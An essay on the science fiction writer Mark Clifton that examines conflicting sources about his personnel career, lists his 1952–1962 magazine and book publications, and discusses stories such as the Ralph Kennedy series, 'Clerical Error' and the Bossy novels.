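# Mark Clifton: From Industrial Personnel Work to 1950s Science Fiction

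## Who was Mark Clifton, and what did he do before he wrote science fiction?

Mark Clifton (1906–1963) was an American science fiction writer who came to the field in middle age after a career in personnel work, now usually called human resources, which involved hiring, interviewing, placing and counselling employees. He left industry about 1950. His first story appeared in May 1952 in *Astounding Science Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell Jr., and over the next ten years he wrote some twenty short stories and three novels. His best-known characters are Bossy, a thinking computer, and Ralph Kennedy, a company personnel director who keeps encountering supposed psychic powers. He and Frank Riley won the 1955 Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year, for the Bossy novel *They'd Rather Be Right*. He died in the autumn of 1963, at fifty-seven.

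Clifton's writing is easy to document because magazines carry dates and bylines, but his earlier career is harder to trace. Almost everything in print about it comes from a letter he wrote to a fellow writer, Judith Merril, and a handful of short reference entries. Most of these entries give no source, and they differ even on his name.

### Name, birthplace and death

Sources disagree on Mark Clifton's middle name and birthplace. The fullest entry, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clifton, Mark*, lists him as Mark Irvin Clifton, born in Philadelphia. DPWiki's *PGRule6/MarkCliftonNotes*, a volunteer's notes for Project Gutenberg, also gives "Irvin" but places his birth only in "the Philadelphia, PA area". Goodreads' *Mark Clifton* gives "Irwin" and Philadelphia, and *Mark Clifton* (Holmes, 2023), a library reference entry, also gives Philadelphia. Only Telltale Books' listing, *Mark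 Clifton*, gives a different birthplace, Cordell, Oklahoma, a small town that was still in Oklahoma Territory in 1906.

The four-to-one majority among the entries doesn't settle where Clifton was born, because compilers of short biographies of minor authors copy one another, and none of these compilers shows where the birthplace came from. Nobody would arrive at Cordell by guessing, which counts in its favour, but it could be the birthplace of some other Mark Clifton.

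Clifton's birth and death dates are slightly better established. Telltale Books lists 24 October 1906 and 25 October 1963, which would mean that he died the day after his fifty-seventh birthday. The usual citation for those dates is an obituary page in the 3 November 1963 issue of the *Daily Breeze*, a Los Angeles-area newspaper. Goodreads lists 1 January 1906 and 1 November 1963, which both look like database defaults for dates with no recorded day. The November date may simply reflect the month of the newspaper notice. The October date is the better choice, though a notice printed on 3 November would fit either.

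Public records could probably settle most of this. Men aged 21 to 35 had to register for the draft on 16 October 1940, about a week before Clifton turned 34, and the registration card recorded date of birth, place of birth and employer. The 1950 census, open to the public since 2022, recorded each person's state of birth, occupation and industry. None of the entries on Clifton cites either source.

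### What a personnel officer did

American manufacturers began to set up personnel departments in large numbers around the First World War. Until then, a foreman typically hired and fired as he liked, and workers left almost as fast as they came. The new departments took over the hiring. In the 1930s or 1940s, an applicant at a large plant would fill in a form about schooling and past jobs, then meet an interviewer who went through it, asked about the gaps and formed a view of the person. Some firms also tested general intelligence, clerical speed or dexterity, a practice they adopted from the US Army's mass testing of recruits in 1917 and 1918. The next step was placement, which meant finding a vacancy that suited the applicant and persuading the foreman to agree. The same office might see the employee again over a transfer, a grievance or a resignation.

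The workload varied greatly. In the Depression, a rumour of a few openings could fill a waiting room with people the firm could not hire. During the Second World War, plants were short of workers and took on thousands of people who had never been inside a factory.

Counselling became part of the job partly through what managers called the "human relations" approach. Its best-known source was a series of studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, near Chicago, in the 1920s and early 1930s. The researchers first studied lighting and rest breaks, but came to think that output depended at least as much on how workers got on with each other and their supervisor, and on whether anyone listened to them. Between 1928 and 1930 the company's interviewers talked with about 21,000 employees. They started with set questions, but employees kept turning to whatever was bothering them, so the interviewers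 let them talk about that instead. The average interview grew from about half an hour to about an hour and a half. Western Electric later employed full-time counsellors, and Elton Mayo of Harvard Business School spread these ideas to managers elsewhere. Critics have since attacked the Hawthorne data, and others complained from early on that listening to workers was a cheap substitute for raising their pay.

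Nobody has established whether Clifton worked in this spirit or for a firm that cared about it. By Holmes's account, he was "the personnel officer of a large corporation" for the greater part of his adulthood. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes him as an industrial psychologist "mostly occupied in personnel work" until he retired around 1950. Neither entry gives his employer, city, industry, starting date or list of posts, or explains why he retired so early, at about forty-three. Holmes's wording implies that Clifton had one employer for his whole career, but no other account confirms this.

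Clifton's job title is uncertain too. "Industrial psychologist" suggests a graduate degree today, but the term was looser in his day. Joseph Tiffin, who began graduate study in psychology at the University of Iowa in 1927 with no thought of industry, recalled in *Dr. Joseph Tiffin* (Tiffin, 2024) that he got into the field "largely by chance", as several of his colleagues had. Tiffin had academic training, but no entry credits Clifton with a degree. The bookseller Abbey's, in its note on *What Have I Done?*, a 2020 collection of Clifton's stories, calls him an "industrial personnel specialist". The record supports only that title or "personnel officer".

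### How many people did he interview?

The best-known fact about Clifton's first career is the number of people he dealt with, though sources give different figures. The largest, "over 200,000", comes from Clifton himself, in a letter to the writer and anthologist Merril (1923–1997). The letter is quoted in *The Science Fiction of Mark Clifton*, a 1980 collection of his stories. Holmes gives a figure of more than 100,000 interviews in a forty-year career. Fantastic Fiction's *Mark Clifton* gives "close to 100,000" people, but almost the same passage appears elsewhere online with "over 200,000", so somebody changed the figure. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives no total, only "many thousands of case histories", which are written records of individual people's backgrounds and behaviour.

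*"What Have I Done?" by Mark Clifton*, a 2020 post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, calculates that Clifton would have had to conduct forty interviews a day over a twenty-year career with 250 working days a year. Its author did not believe that figure. The table below repeats the calculation for other career lengths and for the smaller claim, assuming an eight-hour day spent entirely on interviews.

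| Length of career | Working days | If 200,000 interviews | If 100,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5,000 | 40 a day, 12 minutes each | 20 a day, 24 minutes each |
| 25 years | 6,250 | 32 a day, 15 minutes each | 16 a day, 30 minutes each |
| 40 years | 10,000 | 20 a day, 24 minutes each | 10 a day, 48 minutes each |

The dates allow a career of about twenty-five years at most, starting in 1925, when Clifton was eighteen or nineteen. Holmes's figure of forty years cannot be right, because a forty-year career that ended about 1950 would have begun when Clifton was three or four. Even if Holmes was counting up to Clifton's death in 1963, Clifton would have had to start at sixteen, and he was retired for the last thirteen of those years and spent most of that time writing fiction.

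An interviewer could certainly see thirty-two people on some days, and in a wartime hiring rush might give each applicant five minutes and see far more. It is much harder to believe that Clifton averaged thirty-two a day for a quarter of a century, including the years when firms were hardly hiring. The Hawthorne programme needed a staff of interviewers to reach 21,000 interviews. Clifton may have been counting everyone who passed through his department, or he may have been guessing high in a friendly letter. The smaller figure is strenuous but just about possible, provided that most of the interviews were short and he did little else.

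The more people Clifton interviewed, the less he can have learned about each. Fifteen minutes is long enough to decide whether to hire someone, but too short to record their life history. The figure of "many thousands of case histories" is easier to believe, since 10,000 over twenty-five years is about eight a week. Most likely, Clifton held a very large number of brief interviews and compiled a much smaller number of real histories, and later writers confused the two.

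The letter might clear this up. Merril gave her papers to the National Archive of Canada in Ottawa in 1985 and 1989. Larbalestier, a historian who worked through some of them in 2001, reports in *The New York Nexus* that the collection takes up about 15 metres in over 75 boxes, most of them full of letters. Cummins (2006), in *Judith Merril*, a bibliography, reports that Merril also kept carbon copies of the letters she sent, which were typed single-spaced and ran to five or eight pages. Both sides of an exchange may therefore survive. Clifton is not among the correspondents Larbalestier names, but she was listing famous ones, and she kept finding long correspondences with people she had never heard of. A dated letter in which Clifton described his work would be better evidence than all the reference entries together, though it would still be his own account of himself.

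Cummins found that published lists of Merril's work were often wrong, and that their particular errors showed they came from a single unfinished list Merril had written and circulated. The interview figures may likewise come from Clifton himself. If so, their repetition on half a dozen websites is not further evidence that they are accurate.

### The comparison with Kinsey and Sheldon

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Clifton drew general conclusions from his case histories "after the fashion of Kinsey and Sheldon". An American magazine reader of 1952 would have known both names.

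Alfred Kinsey, a zoologist at Indiana University, spent years collecting and measuring gall wasps before he turned to human sexual behaviour. He and a small staff interviewed people face to face, using a memorised list of several hundred items, and recorded the answers in code. *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* (1948) was based on about 5,300 of these histories. The project eventually gathered some 18,000, less than a tenth of the number Clifton claimed for himself alone. A committee of statisticians who reviewed the book thought well of the interviewing. Their main objection was that Kinsey had used volunteers and members of cooperative groups, so nobody could tell how far his percentages held for American men in general.

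William Sheldon, a psychologist and physician, used photographs of about 4,000 college men to score each physique from 1 to 7 for roundness, muscularity and thinness. He then claimed that physique went with temperament, and reported correlations of about 0.8 in a study of 200 men, which is unusually high for personality research. But Sheldon had made both sets of ratings himself, so he knew what each man's body looked like when he judged the man's character. Later investigators who kept the two judgements apart found much weaker links.

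Like Kinsey and Sheldon, Clifton started from many individual cases and looked for types among them. The comparison is generous to him, though, because they published their methods and numbers, which let critics find the faults. The entries on Clifton list no study, tables or description of how he recorded or sorted what he heard.

An interviewer with Clifton's experience would have known a good deal about how people behave when they want a job, including which boasts recur, how a man accounts for having been fired, and what people believe about their own talents. He was in a position to know which patterns were common among the applicants he met, but they did not represent humanity as a whole. People with secure jobs, the rich and the retired seldom turn up in a hiring office. Applicants also had every reason to shape their answers, which could affect whether they were hired, whereas Kinsey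 could promise his subjects that nothing would follow from what they told him.

He also rarely found out when he was wrong, because the people he rejected went to work elsewhere. As early as 1915, the psychologist Walter Dill Scott reported a trial in which six managers each interviewed the same 36 applicants for sales jobs. The managers disagreed about whether 28 of the applicants belonged in the top or bottom half of the group. Doing more interviews does not fix this problem, and may well make the interviewer more confident.

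### *Opportunity Unlimited*

Clifton may also have written a nonfiction book based on this experience. Open Library's *Opportunity unlimited* (2009) records a career guide by a Mark Clifton, subtitled *What Management Is Looking for in You*. The Chilton Company published the 173-page book in Philadelphia in 1959, and librarians classed it under vocational guidance. The subject fits a retired personnel officer, and the date falls in the years when Clifton was writing for a living or trying to.

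The catalogues do not prove that this is the same man. VIAF, an international file that pools library records by author, lists the guide under his name and dates in *Clifton, Mark, 1906-1963*. But the same entry includes an English–Spanish phrase book for travellers, a French vocabulary of plumbing and a comic about Javanese shadow theatre, so it clearly combines several Cliftons. Open Library's page history shows that a user merged author records in January 2021, which could just as easily have combined two men's records as joined duplicate records for one. The main author line is blank in Texas A&M University Libraries' *Opportunity unlimited*. Neither Holmes nor The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions the book, though the encyclopedia has little reason to list a careers manual.

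Clifton probably wrote the career guide, but this is unconfirmed. A jacket with a biographical note would settle the question, and the copyright files might too. American law at the time required copyright holders to renew after twenty-eight years, and DPWiki gives a renewal number for Clifton's last novel, *When They Come from Space*. If the person who renewed the novel also renewed the career guide in 1987, the same Mark Clifton wrote both. None of the catalogue records describes the guide's contents, so its advice to job seekers is unknown beyond what the subtitle indicates.

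## How did he enter the magazines in 1952, and what did he publish?

Clifton started selling science fiction at a good time. In *The Fifties*, the novelist Barry Malzberg counted perhaps seven science fiction magazines at the end of the 1940s, of which only *Astounding* paid its writers decently. Five years later there were forty, and the best paid three to five cents a word. Campbell, who had edited *Astounding* since late 1937, liked stories that worked through a speculative idea as an engineer would. By 1950 he wanted writers to treat the human mind the same way. Horace Gold, who launched *Galaxy* that October, looked for satire and a wider range of styles and subjects, and believed he could one day reach as many readers as *The Saturday Evening Post*. Malzberg wrote that *Galaxy* outsold *Astounding* almost from the start.

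### The first three stories

"What Have I Done?" came out in *Astounding* for May 1952, when Clifton was forty-five. FantLab's *Astounding Science Fiction, May 1952*, a Russian database page, lists it third among the issue's stories, after stories by the better-known Chad Oliver and Eric Frank Russell. "Star, Bright" followed in *Galaxy* in July and "The Conqueror" in *Astounding* in August. Magazines bought fiction months before publication, so Clifton was probably writing by the second half of 1951. No entry on him explains what made him start writing fiction or how many rejections came first.

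Within three months, Clifton had sold to both leading editors, Campbell of *Astounding* and Gold of *Galaxy*, who were on poor terms at the time. *A Requiem for Astounding* (Rogers, 1964), a fan's history of the magazine, describes how Campbell adopted a cover layout much like *Galaxy*'s in November 1951. Gold accused him of stealing it, and their rivalry sharpened.

Campbell had good reasons to welcome someone like Clifton. In May 1950 he had published L. Ron Hubbard's long article on dianetics, a home-made psychotherapy, after promising readers "a coldly precise engineering description of how the human mind operates". About two thousand letters arrived within two weeks. But Campbell also lost writers to dianetics, because Hubbard gave up fiction for it and A. E. van Vogt very nearly did. Heinlein, Asimov and others no longer automatically offered Campbell their best work first. A retired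 personnel man with ideas about how people think could fill part of that gap. Interest in psychology had also spread through the magazine. FantLab's *Astounding Science Fiction, August 1952* lists an article on psychosomatic illness by Joseph Winter, the doctor who had vouched for dianetics two years earlier.

Campbell wanted stories about psi powers (telepathy, moving objects by thought and the like), but that doesn't fully explain why Clifton wrote them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction identifies "Star, Bright" as the story that introduced his treatment of the subject, and he sold it to Gold.

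### Gold's cuts to "Star, Bright"

Clifton complained in his letters about how Gold edited "Star, Bright" before printing it. The story has come to be described as "editorially savaged", which implies that Gold severely shortened or altered the version Clifton submitted. Several other *Galaxy* writers complained that Gold rewrote their work without asking, so Clifton's complaint is easy to believe, but it is still only one writer's complaint about his editor. The accounts that repeat it don't specify which scenes or how many words were cut.

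Gold evidently liked the result. Author Wars' *Star, Bright* lists reprintings of the story in Donald Wollheim's *Prize Science Fiction* in 1953 and Gold's own *Second Galaxy Reader* in 1954. The story appeared again in 1962 in *The Mathematical Magpie*, Clifton Fadiman's anthology for general readers. Those editors presumably chose from the magazine text, so their approval doesn't show that Clifton's version was worse.

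Clifton continued to deal with Gold after the quarrel, and *Galaxy* published "We're Civilized!" in August 1953 and "A Woman's Place" in May 1955. Over the same three years he sold Campbell seven stories and a novel, perhaps partly because of the cuts and partly because Campbell was more interested in psi powers.

Clifton's views on writing are harder to establish than his grievances. Author Wars lists two essays, "Back to the High Road, Boys!" and "But They Want to Write Them", without a date or place of publication for either. Judging only by their titles, he may have been scolding fellow writers, perhaps over what they were writing and what editors would buy. The bibliography also lists a letter in the September 1952 *Astounding*, one month after "The Conqueror". The letter may not have been about fiction, since Rogers found the magazine's letter column in the 1950s the dullest in the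 field, with almost no discussion of stories.

### Nine stories in 1953

Clifton published nine stories between May and December 1953. He wrote three alone: "The Kenzie Report", "Bow Down to Them" and "Reward for Valor". He wrote the other six with Alex Apostolides. *If* published "Progress Report", *Galaxy* published "We're Civilized!", and *Astounding* published "Solution Delayed", "Crazy Joey", "What Thin Partitions" and "Hide! Hide! Witch!" Holmes incorrectly says that eight of the nine were collaborations.

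"Crazy Joey" (August) was the first Bossy story, and "What Thin Partitions" (September) was the first about Ralph Kennedy. Apostolides therefore helped start both of the series that made Clifton known, though he did not work on either after 1953.

He was twenty-nine that summer and had published no science fiction before. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Apostolides, Alex* describes him as an archaeologist, museum curator and journalist, born in San Francisco in 1923. His one solo story, "Sandy Had a Tiger", appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in August 1958, after which he left the field. Leanpub's *The Teachings of Don Alex*, a memoir by a friend who hiked the California desert with him in the 1970s, covers his archaeological digs in Mexico, his time in the Los Angeles underground press and his long-running radio programme in Texas. It also identifies his sister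 Kleo as the wife of Philip K. Dick, who also began publishing in the magazines in 1952.

Apostolides never told this friend about his science fiction. The friend found out only after Apostolides died in 2005, and calls Clifton "Mark Crafton". The memoir is full of tall stories, and the friend admits to having trouble separating fact from legend, but there seems to be no reason to make up Apostolides's silence. That silence is a pity, because he outlived Clifton by more than forty years and could have explained how they worked together.

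### Frank Riley and the serial

Clifton next published a novel with a different partner, *They'd Rather Be Right*, which ran in *Astounding* in four parts from August to November 1954. Campbell gave no novel in that period more than four instalments. The August issue also contained Tom Godwin's "The Cold Equations", which readers argued about for years. The title *The Forever Machine* came later, with a paperback edition, although Fancyclopedia 3's *Frank Riley* gives it as the serial's original title.

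"Frank Riley" was the pen name of Frank Wilbert Ryhlick (1915–1996), a newspaperman from Hibbing, Minnesota. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Riley, Frank* spells the surname "Rhylick". According to Fancyclopedia 3, he worked at the New York *Daily News* in the late 1930s, served with the marines in the war, and later became travel editor of the *Los Angeles Times*. He also wrote mysteries about a priest, Father Anton Dymek, as well as two mainstream novels and a nonfiction book, *Dixie Demagogues* (1939).

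Science fiction was a sideline for Riley, who, like Apostolides, got into it through Clifton. Fancyclopedia 3 lists "The Execution" (*If*, April 1956) as his first published science fiction story, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists an earlier one, "The Cyber and Justice Holmes" (*If*, March 1955). Both appeared after the serial.

How Clifton divided the work with either man is unknown, but the bylines and dates allow a few inferences. "Crazy Joey" and "Hide! Hide! Witch!" had introduced Bossy before Riley joined the series, so the basic idea belongs to Clifton and Apostolides. Clifton was the only person involved in all three Bossy works, and he had sold five stories by himself before the first joint one appeared, which makes him the obvious senior partner. Rogers, writing ten years later, names both men and then calls the book "Mark Clifton's first novel". None of this shows who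 drafted which chapters, and Clifton could have supplied the plot and left most of the prose to a collaborator.

Collaboration seems to have increased Clifton's output. Working alone, he never published more than three stories in a year. All of his joint fiction appeared between July 1953 and November 1954, and it accounts for the entire increase in output that made 1953 his busiest year. It is not recorded why he then stopped collaborating.

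### What readers thought at the time

*Astounding* polled its readers on every issue and printed the results in a column called "The Analytical Laboratory". Rogers reports that, from April 1953, Campbell paid the first-place author one cent a word above the base rate of three cents, and the runner-up half a cent above it.

"Clerical Error", from February 1956, shows roughly how much Clifton could earn from a story. The contents page of *Astounding Science Fiction* (1956) lists it as the issue's only novelette, filling about thirty pages, or perhaps 12,000 words. Clifton would have earned $360 at the base rate, $420 if it placed second and $480 if it placed first.

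Each instalment of a serial also competed in the poll. A *Magazine Review* (2026) of the same issue reports that Russell's "Call Him Dead" won for September 1955, midway through its three-part run. *They'd Rather Be Right* should therefore have had four chances at the bonus. Results appeared three months after the issue in 1952 and five months after it by 1956, so those for "What Have I Done?" should be in the issue for about August 1952, and those for "Clerical Error" in the issue for about July 1956. Rogers explains the scheme but doesn't report Clifton's placings.

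Campbell gave Clifton, who had been unknown in the spring of 1952, four covers in nineteen issues: "What Thin Partitions" in September 1953, "Hide! Hide! Witch!" in December, the first part of the serial in August 1954, and "Sense from Thought Divide" in March 1955. An editor chooses covers before readers vote on the stories, so these show only that Campbell was confident the stories would sell.

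Malzberg goes much further, writing that for four years Clifton was "the most controversial and influential writer in the magazines". Malzberg was an advocate, who later co-edited Clifton's collected stories. He had also argued that critics underrated the *Astounding* of the 1950s. Black Gate's *Barry N. Malzberg and Bill Pronzini on Astounding Science Fiction* reprints a 1979 note in which the two men explain why six of the ten stories in their anthology of the decade came from that magazine. The covers fit Malzberg's claim about Clifton reasonably well up to early 1955, but Clifton published much less new work after that.

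### Slowing down, 1955 to 1962

The table counts Clifton's short fiction by year. The dates come from Telltale Books, whose list doesn't include magazine names. Most of those names come from The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and individual issues. No magazine has been identified for "Bow Down to Them" or "Reward for Valor."

| Year | *Astounding* | *Galaxy* | *If* | *Fantasy and Science Fiction* | *Amazing* | Unplaced | Novels |
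|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 2 | 1 | | | | | |
| 1953 | 4 | 1 | 2 | | | 2 | |
| 1954 | | | | | | | *They'd Rather Be Right* (serial, *Astounding*) |
| 1955 | 1 | 1 | | | | | |
| 1956 | 1 | | | | | | |
| 1957 | 1 | | | | | | |
| 1958 | 1 | | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 1959 | | | | 1 | | | |
| 1960 | | | | | | | *Eight Keys to Eden* (book) |
| 1961 | | | | | | | |
| 1962 | | | | | 1 | | *When They Come from Space* (serial, *Amazing*, and book) |
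| Total | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Clifton published twelve stories in his first two years and nine in the next nine years. In 1955 he published "A Woman's Place" and "Sense from Thought Divide", the second Ralph Kennedy story. He published only "Clerical Error" in 1956 and only "How Allied", a third Kennedy story, in 1957.

Clifton slowed down three years before the magazine market collapsed, while editors were still buying, so the collapse doesn't explain the slowdown. A court case broke up the main American magazine distributor, and Malzberg counts twenty magazines that closed in 1958 alone, but that year was Clifton's best since 1953. *Fantasy and Science Fiction* published a fourth Kennedy story, "Remembrance and Reflection", in January. *Astounding* ran "The Dread Tomato Addiction", a spoof article on the misuse of statistics, in February, and *If* ran "Do Unto Others" in June.

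He can't have been living on this work either. Malzberg thought a family could just about manage on $5,000 a year in the 1950s. At *Astounding*'s top rate of four cents a word, earning that meant selling 125,000 words a year, roughly ten stories the length of "Clerical Error". Clifton never sold nearly that much on his own, and in 1953, when he published nine stories, he presumably split the payment for six of them. He must have had other income, perhaps from savings, a pension or other writing.

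The spoof was also his last appearance in Campbell's magazine. Nothing on record suggests a quarrel, and the two men may simply have drifted apart. "What Now, Little Man?" appeared in the December 1959 issue of *Fantasy and Science Fiction*, which LibraryThing's *Mark Clifton (1906–1963)* includes among his associated works. In 1960 Doubleday published his second novel, *Eight Keys to Eden*, in hardback, without prior magazine publication. This was a respectable sale in a bad year, since Doubleday was by then one of only three publishers still buying science fiction steadily.

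After publishing nothing in 1961, Clifton finished the Kennedy series with a novel, which *Amazing* serialized in January and February 1962 as "Pawn of the Black Fleet". Doubleday published it the same year as *When They Come from Space*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction correctly places the serial in *Amazing* in the body of its entry, but its list of works gives *Astounding*. Campbell had begun renaming *Astounding* as *Analog* in February 1960, and Rogers notes that "Astounding" was gone from the title by that October.

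"Hang Head, Vandal!" appeared in *Amazing* in April 1962. It was the last story Clifton published, eighteen months before he died.

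## How did personnel work shape his stories?

Clifton drew on his old job in his first published story, "What Have I Done?" The plot begins when the narrator, a psychologist in an employment office, interviews a man looking for work and decides that he isn't human. Classics of Science Fiction quotes the alien asking where he failed the test. In scifiqa's *Employment office encounters an alien masquerading as a human* (2015), a reader trying to find the story recalled that the narrator knew at once because he had conducted about 250,000 interviews. Clifton claimed to have conducted 200,000 himself.

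The narrator then teaches the alien to understand human emotions and pass as a person, much as a counsellor might coach an awkward recruit. In the publisher's description of the 2020 collection on the book site Fable, the narrator uncovers a hidden colony of invaders and tries to bring about their doom, so the coaching is presumably less kind than it looks. According to a blurb on the book database Worlds Without End, the story is bitter and readers won't like Clifton's point.

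### Ralph Kennedy and the poltergeists

The Kennedy stories are the closest to Clifton's working life. Ralph Kennedy is personnel director of Computer Research, a cybernetics firm in Los Angeles. All four short stories take their titles from a couplet by Alexander Pope: "Remembrance and reflection, how allied; What thin partitions sense from thought divide." Pope was comparing animal instinct with human reason. Kennedy comes to think that psi powers work like the sense of smell, which nobody can switch on by thinking about it.

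In *Sense from Thought Divide* (Clifton, 2007), the second story, Kennedy retells the events of "What Thin Partitions" to his general manager, Henry Grenoble. Jennie Malasek, whose mother worked on the production line, threw things and started fires at the factory nursery without anyone seeing how. The teachers couldn't cope with her and sent her to personnel. When Kennedy asked her about it, she had a tantrum. On his desk lay a plastic cylinder of a chemical that Auerbach, a company scientist, hoped would store memories as a brain does. By the end of the tantrum, the cylinder had fallen upward and was pressing against the ceiling.

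Kennedy explains this from Jennie's home life, as a counsellor would. Her mother kept her locked in their room and in the evenings talked aloud about work, saying she had "burned that foreman up" or that somebody had got thrown out. Kennedy thinks Jennie took these phrases literally because she had nobody else to learn from, and so things around her burned and flew.

Auerbach's cylinders can store a psi effect, but nobody at the firm can copy it from one cylinder to another. So Kennedy needs more people like Jennie, and he asks the Pentagon for six male poltergeists, partly as a bluff. The Pentagon treats this as a normal order. A stiff young lieutenant from its Poltergeist Section delivers the first of the six, a man in a turban who calls himself the Swami.

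Kennedy treats the Swami as a job applicant. He asks him to float an ashtray across the room as an aptitude test, and scolds the lieutenant because the army hadn't tested the Swami before bringing him from Washington. The Swami fails. Kennedy identifies him by his accent as a Brooklyn man who has never left New York, and tells the astonished lieutenant that a personnel man recognises people the way a soldier recognises the make of a rifle. He is dictating a rejection when the lieutenant hands him a sealed letter, in which the army explains that it already knows the Swami is a fake, but that strange things happen around him anyway, and tells the firm to get on with production.

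Kennedy rightly thinks the Swami is a fraud and would have rejected him as an applicant. Because he has to keep him, he learns that he was wrong to think the Swami had no powers.

Grenoble orders a séance in Kennedy's office to see how the Swami's methods might fit into company operations. Clifton builds the comedy from factory routine. The table is round because sharp corners are a safety hazard, and Kennedy guesses that Grenoble is working out the labor time, which for six people holding hands for ten minutes comes to one man-hour. Nothing seems to happen, but Kennedy and Auerbach notice that the cylinders on the table have turned to point north. The next morning Grenoble bullies the Swami, who demands to go home. Kennedy calms the Swami with flattery and then tries one approach after another, comparing himself to a chemist breaking down an unknown compound.

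| Approach | What Kennedy tries | How the Swami responds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Explains that the firm only wants to apply scientific method | Snaps that science understands nothing |
| A parable | Describes an aunt who loved rummy and thought other card games sinful | Takes it as proof of an inner voice |
| Asking for instruction | Asks how to reach the same understanding | Demands control over Kennedy's every thought |
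| Inspiration | Promises that the cylinders will record his powers and make him immortal | Runs out of the room |

The last attempt fails, but Kennedy learns the most from it. The Swami runs because he believes he is a fraud and has just seen something that could prove it. Two cylinders then creep across the desk towards the door, as if they had picked up his wish to escape.

Kennedy changes the working conditions. He reasons that a medium who believes in unknowable mysteries can't perform for people openly trying to solve them. He finds the Swami an admiring audience through Jennie's mother, Annie, and through one of his own interviewers, who follows a medium herself. He lets the two women compete to fill a hall, and he wires the Pentagon for a second psychic to give the Swami a rival.

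About 150 people come. The Swami is moving a glowing ball on a black wire when a handbag containing two of the cylinders takes off by itself. The Swami agrees to cooperate in return for a place on the payroll and a hotel suite. After three idle days, he floats into the office on a bathmat, just as his rival, who is at least eighty, arrives and swears to do better. Kennedy announces that the firm is "finally in production".

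Kennedy watches the Swami tell strangers about their private lives and remarks that he could do it too. Nearly every man once knew a little girl with blond pigtails who told tales about him, so a credulous man will take a mention of her as second sight. This is candid of Clifton, a former interviewer, because interviewers can also mistake what is true of nearly everyone for an insight into the person in front of them.

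*When They Come from Space* moves Kennedy into the federal government, which appoints him "extraterrestrial psychologist". According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, aliens stage an invasion and then pretend to repel it, as the first step in a plan to bring humanity to psychological maturity. They think that earlier visitors dazzled primitive people with machines and left them dependent on gods. Kennedy has to cope with both the aliens and his new employers. Clifton had already joked about government bureaucracy with the Pentagon's Poltergeist Section. But the encyclopedia calls federal bureaucracy a typical target of 1950s science fiction, and the record shows Clifton working in industry rather than government, so he did not necessarily draw Kennedy's troubles from experience.

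### "Clerical Error"

"Clerical Error", published in the February 1956 Astounding Science Fiction, is Clifton's most serious story about judging people, though it has no personnel officer in it. It imagines what loyalty checks and security clearances do to science. President Truman had ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in 1947, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory.

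David Storm, a young government scientist, has broken down. Dr Moss, who runs the high-security wing of a mental hospital, wants to perform a lobotomy on him. Dr Kingston, the new head of the division, opposes lobotomies but doesn't have the clearance to see Storm, so he can only read his file. Moss has recorded every treatment and outburst correctly, yet Kingston gets no sense of a human being from the file. Clifton had compiled thousands of case histories, so he must have read many like that, and perhaps written some.

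Kingston concludes that bad selection largely caused Storm's breakdown. The security board trusts people with spotless records who ask no awkward questions, which suited Storm, who had always done what his teachers told him. When a research section needed a head, he was the only cleared man available, and everybody who promoted him followed the rules. He had been a good second man, but as head he had no instructions to follow. He began to have doubts, took them for disloyalty, and collapsed.

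Storm's former chief refuses to declassify him because he wrongly assumes that Storm was close to some great invention. Storm had been asking what a loyal citizen may doubt, and whether science could advance without such doubts. An inspector had overheard him muttering that "our very survival" depended on the answers.

Kingston gets into Storm's cell by putting the wrong number on a form. He finds a hotel room with the same number as the cell and writes an order to move his belongings there, but puts the number of the committal form at the top. The typists copy it, and he signs it. Two attendants collect him at six in the morning, and the more he insists that he is Dr Kingston, the more certain they are that he is mad. Within two days of quiet talk in the cell, Storm is speaking rationally, although he still doesn't believe that his cellmate is a psychiatrist.

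The satire on forms works better than the psychology. Clifton objects to officials who settle a man's fate on paper, yet his hero, Kingston, reconstructs Storm's inner life from the file without a single mistake, using a technique Clifton calls "gestalt empathy". Kennedy is a more believable judge of people because he misjudges the Swami.

### Bossy and the people who would rather be right

In the Bossy stories, two professors build an advanced cybernetic brain. The machine reasons from the facts people give it, without the assumptions they pick up from parents, teachers and neighbours. It can also rid people of false beliefs, and those it treats successfully regain their youth and acquire psi powers. Mabel, an elderly woman with a disreputable past, is one of them.

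In *They'd Rather Be Right*, the treatment works only for people willing to give up their fixed opinions. Most would rather grow old and die than admit they were wrong, which explains the title. Clifton may have brought this idea from his personnel work, since interviewers hear many people deny that anything was their fault.

The public fears Bossy because the machine can think and can show people they are wrong. The title of the second story, "Hide! Hide! Witch!", likens this reaction to a witch hunt. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, this fear almost makes the machine ineffective even though it can confer immortality. The warning is therefore about people, whose pride and panic keep them from using a cure for old age.

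No failure can count against the machine, Bossy, because if the treatment fails, the patient must have clung to some opinion. Kingston mocks this kind of reasoning in "Clerical Error" when he tells Storm's chief that psychiatrists must be scientists because rational people agree that they are, and psychiatrists decide who is rational. Clifton saw the flaw when doctors argued this way, but he and Riley built their novel on much the same argument.

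In *Eight Keys to Eden*, trained experts deal with the problem of fixed assumptions. The review blog Science Fiction Ruminations describes the novel's Extrapolators, or E's, as super-scientists who learn to question even the best-established theories, which makes them the opposite of Storm. The novel's professional settlers are tough, quick-thinking people suited to hardship, and a personnel officer would call it a bad placement to send them to the planet Eden, where life is easy and they have become lazy and quarrelsome.

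Then every trace of the colony disappears, including the clothes. A junior E named Cal comes to investigate and loses his spaceship. Nobody can light a fire or even write in the dirt. Cal has to set aside almost everything people take for granted about technology, and eventually works out that hidden aliens regard human civilisation as the problem.

### Did Clifton believe in psi powers?

Clifton apparently believed that a race with telekinetic powers, the ability to move objects by thought, would soon emerge and replace *Homo sapiens*. The synopsis in Worlds Without End's *The Science Fiction of Mark Clifton* concludes that he was sincere, based on his letters to Merril, some of which appear in the 1980 collection's introduction. The synopsis doesn't quote the letters, and Clifton may have been exaggerating for a friend, but his fiction suggests the same belief.

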